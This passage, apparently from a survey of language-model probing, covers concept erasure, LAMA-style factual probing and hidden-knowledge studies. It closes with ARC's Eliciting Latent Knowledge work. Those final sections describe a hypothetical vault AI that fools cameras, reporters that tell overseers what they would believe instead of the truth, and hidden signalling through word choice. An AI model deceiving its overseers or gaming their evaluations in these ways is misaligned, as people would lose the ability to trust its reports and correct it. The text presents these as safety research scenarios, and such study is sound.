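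INLP also removes only what a linear probe can find. After Ravfogel and colleagues erased gender from word vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy fell to 49%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85% of the time. The later layers of a language model are also nonlinear. When Elazar and colleagues erased the 12 tags from any one of BERT's first seven layers, probes on the layers above lost only 6 to 13 points.

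### When the probe picks the wrong direction

Removing random directions shows how much damage to expect from a projection of that size. It doesn't show whether the projection removed the intended property, because the probe that chose the directions may have learned a spurious feature. Elazar and colleagues had warned about this. In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that it can happen even under conditions far more favorable than those in practice.

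They assume that some of the numbers in a hidden state encode only the property to be erased, that the rest encode only the model's main task, and that the property's numbers separate its two classes perfectly. The probe therefore can't gain any accuracy by using the main-task numbers. It will still use them if they happen to separate the classes on the hardest examples, those closest to the boundary an ideal probe would draw.

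This happens because of the margin, the distance from the boundary to the nearest example. The linear support vector machines in INLP maximize the margin, and logistic probes on separable data approach the same solution if they train for long enough. In the example above, the first number separates nouns from verbs by itself, with a margin of 1. "Dog" and "eat" are exactly that far from the boundary, and their second numbers also match their classes. Tilting the weights to (1, 1) puts all four words 1.41 from the boundary, so training leads toward this solution. Yet the second number by itself can't distinguish nouns from verbs, since it is positive for one noun and one verb and negative for the other two words.

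Now suppose a model uses only the sign of the second number to answer some question unrelated to nouns and verbs, and gets all four words right. The projection sets that number to zero for "dog" and "eat", so the model can only guess on those two, and its expected accuracy falls to 75%. A researcher using amnesic probing would conclude that the model relied on the difference between nouns and verbs, which it never used. Kumar and colleagues also prove that later rounds of INLP can't repair this damage, and that enough rounds can shrink the whole state to zero.

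To test this on real text, they needed classifiers that certainly didn't use the property. Like Ravichander and colleagues, they trained these classifiers on data in which the property never varied. One classifier decided whether a sentence contradicted another, and the property to erase was the presence of negation words like "nobody" and "never". Erasing negation should have made no difference, but whenever negation correlated with contradiction in the data that INLP used, the classifier guessed at random afterwards. Two classifiers for Twitter posts fell below 60% accuracy when INLP erased the author's gender or race. This is hard to avoid because INLP stops only when no probe can predict the property better than chance. As long as the features for the main task also predict the property, INLP will go on removing them.

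Stopping the erasure early can make the classifier more sensitive to the property. In a synthetic task where sentence length was the irrelevant property, by the time the classifier's accuracy began to drop, changing a sentence's length shifted its predicted probability by about 25 percentage points, more than before the erasure. The projection had mixed length into the numbers that the classifier used.

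Kumar and colleagues propose a spuriousness score to detect this. It looks only at the minority group, the examples that go against the correlation. For contradiction and negation, these are contradictions without a negation word and non-contradictions with one. If f is the classifier under test,

spuriousness(f) = | 1 − (accuracy of f on the minority group) / (accuracy of a clean classifier on the minority group) |.

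If a clean classifier gets 80% of these examples right and f gets 60%, the score is 0.25. A score of zero means f does as well as a classifier that never used negation. The clean classifier is again trained on data where the property is constant. The same score works for a probe, with the two labels swapped. In both cases, computing the score requires labels for both properties, so a researcher can check only for a spurious feature they already suspect.

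The proof covers probes that look for the widest margin, and the experiments show that ordinary training on real text causes similar problems. These results don't show that every edit based on a probe fails. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) compared several on BERT, using sentences with subjects like "the boy with the keys", where the verb has to agree with the first noun. They measured how completely an edit changed the first noun's number and how well it preserved the second's, and combined the two into a reliability score between 0 and 1. In the last layer, INLP scored 0.46. AlterRep, which used the same classifiers but moved the state to the opposite side of the boundary (from singular to plural) instead of erasing the property, scored 0.83. The researchers suggest that AlterRep did better because English has no sentence whose subject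 lacks number, so an erased state doesn't correspond to anything the model could have read.

### Mean projection and LEACE

Researchers can erase a property without using a probe to choose directions. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) proposed mean projection, which removes the direction from one class's average state to the other's. In the example above, the nouns average (2, 0) and the verbs (−2, 0). The direction between them is (4, 0), so a single projection sets the first number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. One mean projection removed gender from word vectors as well as 10 to 15 rounds of INLP did. INLP also changed the vectors in other ways, but adding random projections to the mean projection produced the same changes, so INLP's extra rounds probably did little that was specific to gender.

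*LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and others, proves that no linear classifier can get a lower loss than a constant guess exactly when all classes have the same average state. This holds for any convex loss, including cross-entropy. With such a loss, replacing each state with its class average never increases a linear classifier's loss. If the averages are equal, this replacement makes all the inputs identical, so the classifier can do no better than a constant guess.

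Many edits make the averages equal. The LEACE method (for least-squares concept erasure) uses the one that changes the states least:

h′ = h − W⁺PW(h − μ),

where μ is the average of all the states. W rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, P picks out the part that correlates with the label, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling. In the four-word example, LEACE replaces the first number with minus the second. That equalises the class averages with a mean squared change of 4, compared with 5 for mean projection.

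In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the BERT experiments with all three methods on the three properties they had the data for. They measured word-prediction accuracy with visible words, which was again 94.1% before erasure.

| Property | INLP | Random, same number | Mean projection | Random, same number | LEACE | Random, same number |
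|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | 8.7 | 4.7 | 79.5 | 94.0 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6 | 4.9 | 65.4 | 93.9 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0 | 90.2 | 86.9 | 94.1 | 90.2 | 94.0 |

With INLP, two of the three properties now failed the random control because removing random directions did more damage than removing the chosen ones. This contradicts the original result for the 45 tags, where random removal had left accuracy at 56.5%. INLP needed more rounds this time, and the number of rounds depends partly on the random seed. With mean projection or LEACE, all three properties passed. Those methods removed between 12 and 45 directions, and removing that many at random had almost no effect.

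The better methods therefore support the claim that BERT uses all three properties, but they find much smaller effects. Erasing dependency relations lowered BERT's accuracy by 87 points in the original study, but by 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. LEACE's figures are probably closer to the truth, because a linear probe did about equally badly after either method and LEACE changed the states less. The 45 tags also now matter more than dependency relations, which reverses the original order. The evidence is still narrow, since it covers one model and three properties and comes from a single run.

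The effect also occurs in models other than BERT. *LEACE* describes erasing part of speech from every layer of seven larger or newer models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. INLP would have reduced these models to producing gibberish. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, so the choice of method again greatly affected how important the property seemed.

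Neither method solves the problem of correlated properties. If "dog" and "eat" were four times as common as "theory" and "ponder", the nouns would average (1.4, 0.6) and the verbs (−1.4, −0.6), and mean projection would again remove part of the second number. He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* that when two properties correlate, linearly erasing one across a whole dataset must either remove every linear trace of the other or leave the erased property readable among examples that share the same value of the other. After using LEACE on four image models, they could still read the erased attributes within such groups. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed in 2020 that erasing gender from vectors across all professions might still leave it readable among nurses alone.

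Some of the 23 points that BERT lost when LEACE erased the 45 tags may therefore be due to the loss of features that merely correlate with part of speech. Giving the correct tags back can't show how many points, because the tags would also partly make up for the loss of those features.

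## Fill-in-the-blank tests of factual knowledge

Critics of linguistic probing could argue that finding parts of speech in hidden states proves little, because a sentence already contains the information needed to tag its words. Tests of factual knowledge differ because the prompt doesn't contain the answer. A model that completes "Dante was born in" with "Florence" must have learned the answer in training or guessed well. Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a test called LAMA (Language Model Analysis) in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?*

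### The LAMA test

LAMA stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, born-in, Florence). Petroni and colleagues wrote one template for each relation, filled in the subject and left the object blank, as in "Dante was born in ___." BERT was trained to predict hidden words, so it needed no further training for this test. It ranked about 21,000 single-token candidates and scored a point if the correct one came first.

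Petroni and colleagues defined a model as knowing a fact if it could fill in the blank. They used the word "knowing" because they were comparing language models with knowledge bases, databases that answer queries like (Dante, born-in, X). Engineers often build these by running extraction software over text. On 34,039 facts from the database Wikidata, covering 41 relations, the larger version of BERT got 32.3% right. An extraction system got 33.8%, even though they had given it sentences stating the facts and helped it match the names. Always giving a relation's most common answer got 22.0%.

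For some relations, a different template produced more correct answers, so Petroni and colleagues treated the scores as a lower bound on the model's factual knowledge. The scores are a lower bound only if the correct answers reflect knowledge, and they warned that BERT might merely have learned which words tend to appear together. LAMA used no trained probe, so one worry from the part-of-speech dispute, that a probe might have memorised the answers, didn't apply.

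### Names and negations

BERT correctly gave French as the native language of the actor Jean Marais, but it gave Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi, a French actor with an Italian-sounding name. Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze (2019), in *E-BERT*, concluded that BERT often based its answers on names. They deleted the LAMA questions whose answer appears in the subject's name, such as who makes the Apple Watch. They also had BERT complete sentences like "Jean is a common name in the following language: ___", and deleted a question if the correct answer was among its top three answers.

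On the remaining questions, the smaller version of BERT scored 20.2%, down from 29.2%. The filters probably also removed some facts that BERT did know, so the fall alone doesn't prove that it was guessing. A variant that received a vector for the person or thing in place of the name had no spelling to guess from, and its score fell only from 29.1% to 28.2%, which is better evidence that BERT was guessing.

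Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, inserted "not" into LAMA's sentences. BERT completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", at probabilities of about 0.6 and 0.7 respectively. Across the many-to-one relations, such as place of birth, the larger BERT kept the same top answer after negation 45% of the time, and one version of ELMo kept it 89% of the time. In most datasets, adding "not" to a sentence changed the ranking of the candidates less than replacing the sentence's subject did, for example replacing Einstein with Newton in a sentence about Einstein's birthplace.

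The test is a little unfair, because "Birds cannot ___" has many acceptable answers and the model can't decline to answer. BERT may well have stored a link between birds and flying. But if it ranks "fly" first whether that makes the sentence true or false, the ranking is poor evidence that BERT represents "birds can fly" as true. Giving the same answer to a sentence and its negation also fails Herrmann and Levinstein's coherence requirement for beliefs.

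A single misleading word could also change BERT's answer. Kassner and Schütze took questions that BERT had answered correctly and put a wrong answer in front of each, as in "Talk? Birds can ___", which BERT completed with "talk". When the wrong answer was one that BERT had ranked highly, accuracy on many-to-one relations fell from 100% to 40%, compared with 78% when the added word was random.

### Tuning the prompts

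If LAMA's scores were a lower bound, better prompts should raise them. In *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (2019), Zhengbao Jiang and others collected alternative prompts by mining text and paraphrasing, and kept those that worked best on a separate set of facts. The best single prompt for each relation raised the smaller BERT's score from 31.1% to 34.1%, and combining several prompts raised it to 39.6%.

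*AutoPrompt* (2020), by Taylor Shin and others, used an algorithm to write the prompts. The algorithm starts with placeholder tokens after the subject and repeatedly replaces one with the word that should most increase the probability of the correct answers on the training facts. The resulting prompts rarely look like English; the one for a person's employer was "X 1987adeNBC computing succeeded ___". Overall, the algorithm's prompts scored 42.2%.

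Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, dropped words altogether. Their method, OptiPrompt, directly tunes the vectors that BERT receives in place of words. BERT's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the prompt vectors to minimise

loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(correct object | subject, prompt),

where the sum runs over N training facts for one relation. They used 800 facts for training and 200 for development, none of them in LAMA. Five vectors per relation, which amount to 3,840 adjustable numbers, reached 47.6%. Starting from the vectors of the handwritten template raised this to 48.6%.

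By this point the method closely resembled training a probe, so Hewitt and Liang's question applied again: did the tuned prompts retrieve facts from BERT, or did they learn the answers from the training facts?

### Learning the facts from other facts

A program can answer some of LAMA's questions by learning from other facts in Wikidata. Researchers had assumed this was impossible, because knowing Dante's birthplace doesn't help to predict John Donne's, but some answers in Wikidata are much more common than others. In LAMA, the answer is Antarctica for 72% of the questions about continents and French for 60% of those about native languages. A program that always gave the most common answer in the training facts got 17.3% of LAMA right. A Naive Bayes classifier, which also weighs each word in the subject's name, got 24.6%. It learned, for example, that anything with "football" in its name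 probably belongs to FIFA. It got 62% of the questions about manufacturers right.

To find out whether prompts exploit these patterns, Zhong and colleagues tuned them on a copy of BERT with random weights, much as Zhang and Bowman had probed an untrained network for parts of speech. A random network contains no facts, so any correct answer must come from the tuning. On a slightly reduced version of LAMA, OptiPrompt scored 50.8% with the trained BERT and 19.9% with the random one. Nearly all of the random network's correct answers were the most common answer for the relation.

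So tuning could reach about two-fifths of OptiPrompt's score without using anything BERT had learned. Subtracting one score from the other would be wrong, though, because the trained BERT may have learned some of the facts that the random one got right by luck. The control can also miss prompts that get facts right just by producing the most common answer. AutoPrompt scored 0% on the random network, apparently because its search found nothing it could use there. Yet with the trained BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time, and its prompt for employers nearly always produced "IBM".

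Results for individual relations show how differently the same tuning can work:

| Relation | Handwritten prompt | OptiPrompt | OptiPrompt, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of | 73.8 | 56.7 | 0.0 |
| Place of birth | 21.1 | 20.6 | 0.3 |
| Genre | 0.8 | 63.6 | 55.3 |
| Country of citizenship | 0.0 | 47.1 | 10.0 |

Tuning recovered no additional birthplaces and lowered the score for capitals. Most of the improvement on genre could have come from learning the most common answer. On citizenship, tuning seems to have recovered facts that BERT already had. The handwritten template, "X is ___ citizen", tends to draw adjectives such as "Danish", but only country names count as correct.

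Zhong and colleagues then split LAMA into 10,546 easy facts and 23,493 hard ones. They called a fact easy if Naive Bayes or either of two versions of BERT could predict it. They had trained both versions of BERT on the same facts, one starting from random weights and the other from random word vectors.

| Prompts | Easy facts | Hard facts |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined and paraphrased | 47.0 | 25.6 |
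| AutoPrompt | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| OptiPrompt | 75.6 | 33.0 |

AutoPrompt beat the handwritten prompts by 27 points on the easy facts but by only 2 on the hard ones, so most of its gain probably came from patterns in the training facts. OptiPrompt gained 34 points on the easy facts and nearly 9 on the hard ones, which suggests that it also drew more out of BERT. The hard set may still contain guessable facts, as Zhong and colleagues acknowledge, because their three models could have missed some patterns. Tuning could also replace a correct answer with a common one. When asked for the continent of Snowdon, a mountain in Wales, BERT answered "Europe" with a mined prompt but "Antarctica" with AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt.

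### Hidden knowledge

LAMA suited models like BERT, which fill in masked words. *BEAR* (2024) criticises LAMA's reliance on this task and proposes a replacement that also works for models that predict the next token, as chatbots do. Other researchers returned to hidden states to look for facts that a model doesn't state under any prompt. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) defined this idea precisely in *Inside-Out*.

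They start with a question, a set of plausible answers and some way of scoring each answer. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher than the incorrect one:

K = (pairs with score(correct) > score(incorrect)) / (all correct–incorrect pairs).

K is close to an AUROC computed separately for each question. An external score may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal score may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score gives a higher average K than every external score, by a statistically significant margin.

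One question put to Gemma-2-9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares the name B58 with a BMW engine.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of producing it | Probability of calling it correct | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
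| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈0 | ≈0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would have output "BMW" about three-quarters of the time. It did better when Gekhman and colleagues asked it whether each proposed answer was correct, but only the probe ranked both correct answers above all the others.

The full study covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, the researchers sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model grade them, and added the reference answer if it was missing. They trained a linear probe on one correct and one incorrect answer to each of 2,000 other questions, most of which the model could answer. For every model and relation, the probe gave a higher K than the best of three external scores. K was 40% higher on average, ranging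 from 14% higher for Llama to 57% higher for Gemma. For 7.2% of questions, the probe ranked the reference answer above every wrong one, even though the model had not produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%.

The practical benefit was smaller than you would expect from these figures. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the candidates had always included the reference answer, accuracy would have been 32.0%.

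### Which controls the study applied

Gekhman and colleagues guarded against several of the problems found in LAMA. They avoided relations with few possible answers, such as continents, removed questions that contained the reference answer, and kept the probe's training questions separate from the test questions. They also took the wrong answers from the model's own output, because a probe trained on made-up wrong answers might learn only which answers the model is likely to give.

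But they report no control task and no comparison with a randomly initialised model, although one of them, Yonatan Belinkov, had reviewed such controls in *Probing Classifiers*. They also didn't change the hidden states to test whether the model's answers depend on what the probe found. The missing random-model control matters most, because the probe learned from 2,000 labelled questions on the same four relations, while the external scores used no labels. Some of the gap could therefore come from what the probe learned from those labels, as happened with tuned prompts.

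The Volvo question, for example, passed the filter because the reference answer was "Volvo Buses" and the question contained only "Volvo". A probe that had learned that product names often include the maker's name would rank these six answers correctly without knowing anything about the bus. Shared surnames might help in the same way with questions about couples. But names offer fewer clues to authors and record labels, and the probe beat the external scores on those questions too.

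The definition also requires the internal score to beat every possible external one, but the study tested only three. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) describe a model whose output held most of what a probe had found. They asked the model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time. A probe separated the valid conclusions from the others with an AUROC of 0.96, while the difference between the model's own scores for "yes" and "no" reached 0.89. Raising the threshold for answering "yes" increased accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage shrank to 0.008.

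A misplaced threshold can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers with each other rather than with a threshold. A more relevant result of theirs is that when a model wrote its own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.82 for a probe on the hidden states. *Inside-Out* reports no such baseline, although short names would provide less information for one.

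Better prompts might also bring out some of the knowledge that seems hidden. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), which Gekhman co-wrote, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia without looking at hidden states. It counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it when given the article's preceding text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without step-by-step reasoning they failed to recall 25–33%. Part of this difference comes from the definitions, since one success in context was enough for encoding, while recall required correct answers to four differently worded questions. Still, the models produced these facts in the right context, so a failure to answer one prompt isn't evidence that only a probe can find the answer.

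## The diamond vault: eliciting knowledge in the worst case

Gekhman and colleagues knew that their probe was right about the Volvo B58 because they had a reference answer. Nobody has reference answers for the questions that worry AI safety researchers most. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), explores this problem through a story about a diamond.

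### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a building, the SmartVault, full of sensors and machinery for protecting a diamond. The machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. Its core is a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People judge how good the predicted footage looks, a second model learns to imitate their judgements, and a search picks the actions that the second model scores highest.

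The score depends only on what the camera shows. A plan that hangs a picture of the diamond in front of the camera can produce the same footage as a plan that traps the burglar, and so get the same score. Extra cameras would make tampering harder, but a more capable AI might find a way to fool them all.

Christiano and colleagues would rather get the answer from the predictor, which must have taken the tampering into account to forecast the footage correctly. They add a reporter, a second output that reads the predictor's computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The reporter is in effect a probe, though it may be far larger than a linear one. The obvious way to train it is to have people label scenes they fully understand, perhaps ones where a weak AI ran the vault and tampered clumsily. The hope is that the reporter will then also be accurate on scenes people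 don't understand.

### Two reporters with the same training score

This training could produce either of two reporters, a direct translator or a human simulator. To describe them exactly, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the predictor and the person both use Bayes nets, which are networks of variables with arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the person's has a single variable for where the diamond is. The direct translator finds the diamond among the points and sets the person's variable to match. The human simulator uses only the actions and the predicted footage to work out what a person who saw them would conclude.

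These are their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?"

| What happens | What the footage shows | Person's label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A burglar takes the diamond in full view | Empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A burglar takes it behind a fake picture, which later tears | Diamond, then a torn picture | No | No | No |
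| A burglar takes it behind a perfect fake | Diamond | Yes (wrong) | No | Yes |

People can label the first three kinds of scene correctly, so only those belong in the training set. The two reporters give the same answers on these scenes and therefore have the same loss. Adding scenes of the fourth kind would penalise the direct translator, because the person would label them wrongly. In general, any labelling mistake favours the human simulator.

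"Looks safe to a person" is thus a spurious feature that coincides with "is safe" throughout the training set. Exposing such a feature, whether with negated sentences or with Kumar and colleagues' spuriousness score, requires labelled examples that break the correlation. Here those examples are the perfect fakes, which nobody can label.

Christiano and colleagues consider having one person run the vault, try to fool a second person, and then supply the labels, since someone who stages a theft knows what happened. Suppose people could in principle think of a hundred flaws in the camera's software. The operator thinks of flaws 7, 9 and 42 and exploits flaw 9. The observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training penalises it. Training doesn't penalise a reporter that simulates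 an ideally careful observer, who checks all hundred flaws, but this reporter would still fail when the AI exploits a physical effect that no person has thought of.

AI assistants could help people understand more, but perhaps not enough. Training a network to predict how proteins fold may take much less computation than training one that can also explain the folding to people. If so, some of the predictor's knowledge will stay out of reach for any assistant trained with about as much computation.

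### The builder and the breaker

ARC judges such proposals through a game between a builder and a breaker. The builder proposes a way to train the reporter. The breaker describes a test case, which is one way the predictor and the people might work. The builder then describes the reporter that the training should produce in that case, and the breaker describes a bad one that it could produce instead. Unless the builder can show that the breaker's story is inconsistent, the proposal fails and the builder needs another.

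A story counts as a counterexample only if the model understands the question, gives an unambiguously wrong answer, and knows that the answer is wrong. Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, but they list signs of it. One sign is that some feature of the model's computation reliably tracks the fact and improves the model's predictions. This is close to what amnesic probing tries to establish, and it is a much stronger requirement than decodability. In the discussion under *ARC's first technical report*, the post that announced the work, one of them conceded that they had no precise definition of "unambiguous" either. He saw little need for one while every proposal still failed on clear cases.

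The breaker only has to show that a failure is possible, not that it is likely. For example, no real network is a tidy Bayes net, but a predictor could reason like one about some things some of the time, and that is enough for a counterexample. Christiano and colleagues use this standard because they fear that a method which works on human-level AI could stop working soon afterwards, with little warning and no time to develop another. A method that works however the predictor turns out would remove that worry. Extreme cases are also simpler to think through than realistic ones.

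### One regulariser and its counterexample

Since labels can't separate the two reporters, Christiano and colleagues turn to how the reporters compute their answers. A regulariser is a penalty added to the training loss:

total = loss on the labels + λ × penalty,

where λ sets the penalty's weight. The two reporters have the same loss on the labels, so training should favour whichever has the lower penalty.

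One proposal relies on the fact that the predictor computes the footage last, since the footage depends on everything else. The proposal therefore penalizes the reporter for the computation the predictor has done by the time it produces the values the reporter reads, plus the reporter's own computation.

Suppose the predictor works through the future in 100 steps. A burglar puts a fake picture in front of the camera at step 20 and takes the diamond at step 30, and the picture tears at step 80. The direct translator can answer "no" once the predictor has reached step 30. The human simulator can't answer until step 80, when the predictor has worked out whether a person would notice. The penalty therefore favours the direct translator, as intended.

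The breaker replies with a third reporter, which stops as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be in the room or that a person will believe it is. People are always right in the training scenes, so this shortcut causes no errors there. If the predictor is so large that every further step takes a lot of computation, looking for the shortcut saves more computation than it requires, and the reporter that uses it receives a lower penalty.

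After training, a burglar permanently replaces the camera feed with a perfect fake at step 20. The burglar will take the diamond at step 30 only if nobody can ever find out. At step 20 it is still uncertain whether the theft will happen, but already certain that no person will believe it did. The third reporter stops at step 20 and answers "yes".

Another proposal is to penalise answers that are inconsistent across different inputs. Contrast-consistent search, which followed a year later, tests a simple version of this idea on real language models. Christiano and colleagues already suspected that some untruthful reporter could pass any such check, since answers can be consistent without being true. A human simulator, for example, could easily accept "the diamond is in the room" and reject its negation.

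### Ontology identification

The counterexamples all assume that the predictor and humans represent the world in different terms. An ontology here is the set of things and properties that a description of the world uses. Ontology identification is the special case of ELK in which the predictor does straightforward inference in a model of the world that corresponds in some way to the human one, and the task is to find that correspondence.

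A predictor might represent atoms where people think of diamonds and burglars. It might also forecast social trends from abstract principles that don't refer to any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about a messier case, in which people wouldn't recognise the predictor's internal structures as concepts at all.

A mismatch like this undermines the most natural regulariser, a penalty on complexity. The penalty favours the direct translator, which looks things up in the predictor, only while that lookup is simpler than the model of human reasoning that the human simulator needs. The lookup gets more complicated as the predictor's terms move further from human ones, from solid objects to molecules, atoms and fields, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Beyond some point the penalty favours the human simulator.

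Hewitt and Liang's preference for simple probes guards against memorised labels, but not against a probe that reads the wrong property. A linear probe couldn't simulate a person by itself, but it might not have to. A language model trained on human writing probably already represents what people would say, and a linear probe could read that instead of what the model represents as true.

### The prize contest and ARC's later work

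In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) invited the public to play builder. *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered between $5,000 and $50,000 for a training strategy that survived all the counterexamples so far. A proposal could win even if the breaker then found a new counterexample. ARC received 197 proposals, according to its *ELK prize results* (March 2022), and awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000. It had a counterexample for every main family of proposals and had already considered most of the approaches.

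Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that the reporter's answers should change smoothly. Suppose that in a series of thefts, a screen placed in front of the camera takes 1 second to go up, then half a second, then a quarter, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames. The ninth and tenth attempts are nearly the same event, so the direct translator describes them in nearly the same way, while the human simulator switches abruptly from "stolen" to "safe". A penalty on abrupt changes should therefore favour the direct translator.

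The counterexample is a predictor that represents the world as a list of sentences. Inserting "not" into one of them barely changes the predictor's state but greatly changes the world it describes, so a truthful reporter's answers must change abruptly too.

The most popular idea was to reward the reporter for answers that help a second AI with some task, on the theory that the truth is more useful than a person's guess. The Alignment Research Center replied that a reporter could also help the second AI by hiding information in its choice of words, or in answers that people can't check.

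In November 2022, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), proposed instead to find out why the predictor normally forecasts a diamond on camera, and to raise an alarm when it makes the same forecast for another reason. Normally the image stays the same between frames because light keeps reflecting off the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a burglar swaps in a replica, the image stays the same because the burglar chose one that looks right. This approach wouldn't require translating the predictor's concepts into human ones, but it would require a definition of "explanation", which ARC didn't have, and a way to find explanations in large networks. The alarm could also go off when nothing is wrong, because a new way of protecting the diamond would be a new reason for seeing it on camera. In an early trial, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky''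 Language Models* (2025) found that detectors worked well on only some tasks.

*A bird's eye view of ARC's research* describes most of the original report's approaches as alternatives that the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer pursues. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that in 2025 the center adopted a narrower goal, which is to do better than random sampling at estimating what a network will output. One of its best results is an algorithm that estimates the average output of a simple network from its weights. On average over random choices of weights, the algorithm needs less computation to reach a given accuracy than running the network on random inputs does.

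In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026), Michael Winer hopes that such methods will one day estimate how often a trained model would cause a catastrophe, even if no test has triggered one. He writes that anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" and that nobody has turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ELK remains unsolved, and in 2026 researchers at Anthropic still cited it as an example of an alignment task on which people struggle to judge success.

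### Two standards of success

A linguistic probe's accuracy is averaged over a human-labelled dataset, so a few wrong tags lower the score only slightly. But a solution to ELK has to work on every question where the model clearly knows the answer, including questions that nobody can label.

Take 10,000 scenes, ten of which contain a theft behind a perfect fake. (The numbers are again invented, and the predictor foresees everything.)

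| Reporter | Matches people's labels | Matches the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Direct translator | 9,990 | 10,000 |
| Human simulator | 10,000 | 9,990 |

The human simulator scores best when people supply the labels. Even against perfect labels it would score 99.9%, an excellent result for a probe, but it would still fail as a solution to ELK because it is wrong about all ten hidden thefts.

The linguists' controls might not detect a probe that reports what a person would conclude instead of what is true. If the predictor already represents the person's conclusion, a small probe could read it and still be bad at memorising random labels, so its selectivity would be high. A randomly initialised network would contain no such representation, so the probe would beat that baseline as well. It could also pass an erasure test, because the person's conclusion depends on the predicted footage, and erasing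 the features that represent the conclusion could easily damage the prediction.

A reporter can also succeed at ELK but be a poor probe. Christiano and colleagues require that it never give an answer the model unambiguously knows to be worse than another. If the model is bad at predicting thefts, a truthful reporter will repeat its mistakes and score badly against the facts, but it will still meet this requirement. The reporter may also have to be complicated, which a linguist would consider a flaw in a probe. The remaining requirements are practical ones. The model must still perform its original task about as well as before, and adding the reporter must not greatly increase the compute needed to train or run the model.

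The two fields also differ in what counts as evidence. A critic of a linguistic probe normally has to produce an experimental result, as Zhong and colleagues did when they tuned prompts on a BERT with random weights, whereas a critic of an ELK proposal needs only a coherent story of how it could fail. The standard for accepting a proposal is less demanding than this suggests, because a proposal succeeds when people have tried hard to find a counterexample and failed. In *My research methodology*, Christiano put the chance of finding an alignment strategy that passes this kind of test at 25–50%. Passing would not prove that the strategy is safe, since a counterexample might have been missed.

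### Whether the standard is too strict

Real networks may never behave as they do in the breaker's stories, and the breaker would then be rejecting methods that would have worked. ARC's own examples give this objection some support. In 2022 it proposed small test versions of the problem, such as a grid world with a diamond, two cameras and a robber. It predicted that ordinary training on labels would probably solve them, because a human simulator would be no easier to learn there than a direct translator. A commenter on *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* asked for a less ambitious programme that would improve and test the assumptions researchers already make when they analyse a model.

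In ARC's first reply, Christiano and colleagues argue that they can test many strategies on paper in the time it takes to try one out, and that current models are too weak to show some of the failures they care about. Even without a solution, the counterexamples show where a method is likely to break and what to watch for. ARC also welcomed experiments that might produce a practical method for large networks, even if it wouldn't work on arbitrarily capable ones.

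A better reply is that the ten hidden thefts are rare in a random sample of scenes, but the AI guarding the vault doesn't choose its plans at random. It searches for plans that people will rate highly, and if the reporter calls a hidden theft safe, nothing steers the search away from it. The reporter's average accuracy on ordinary scenes is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on the plans the AI will pick. This argument is much weaker when nothing is optimising against the probe, as when a researcher uses one to study a finished model. A method that is right 95% of the time can be very useful there.

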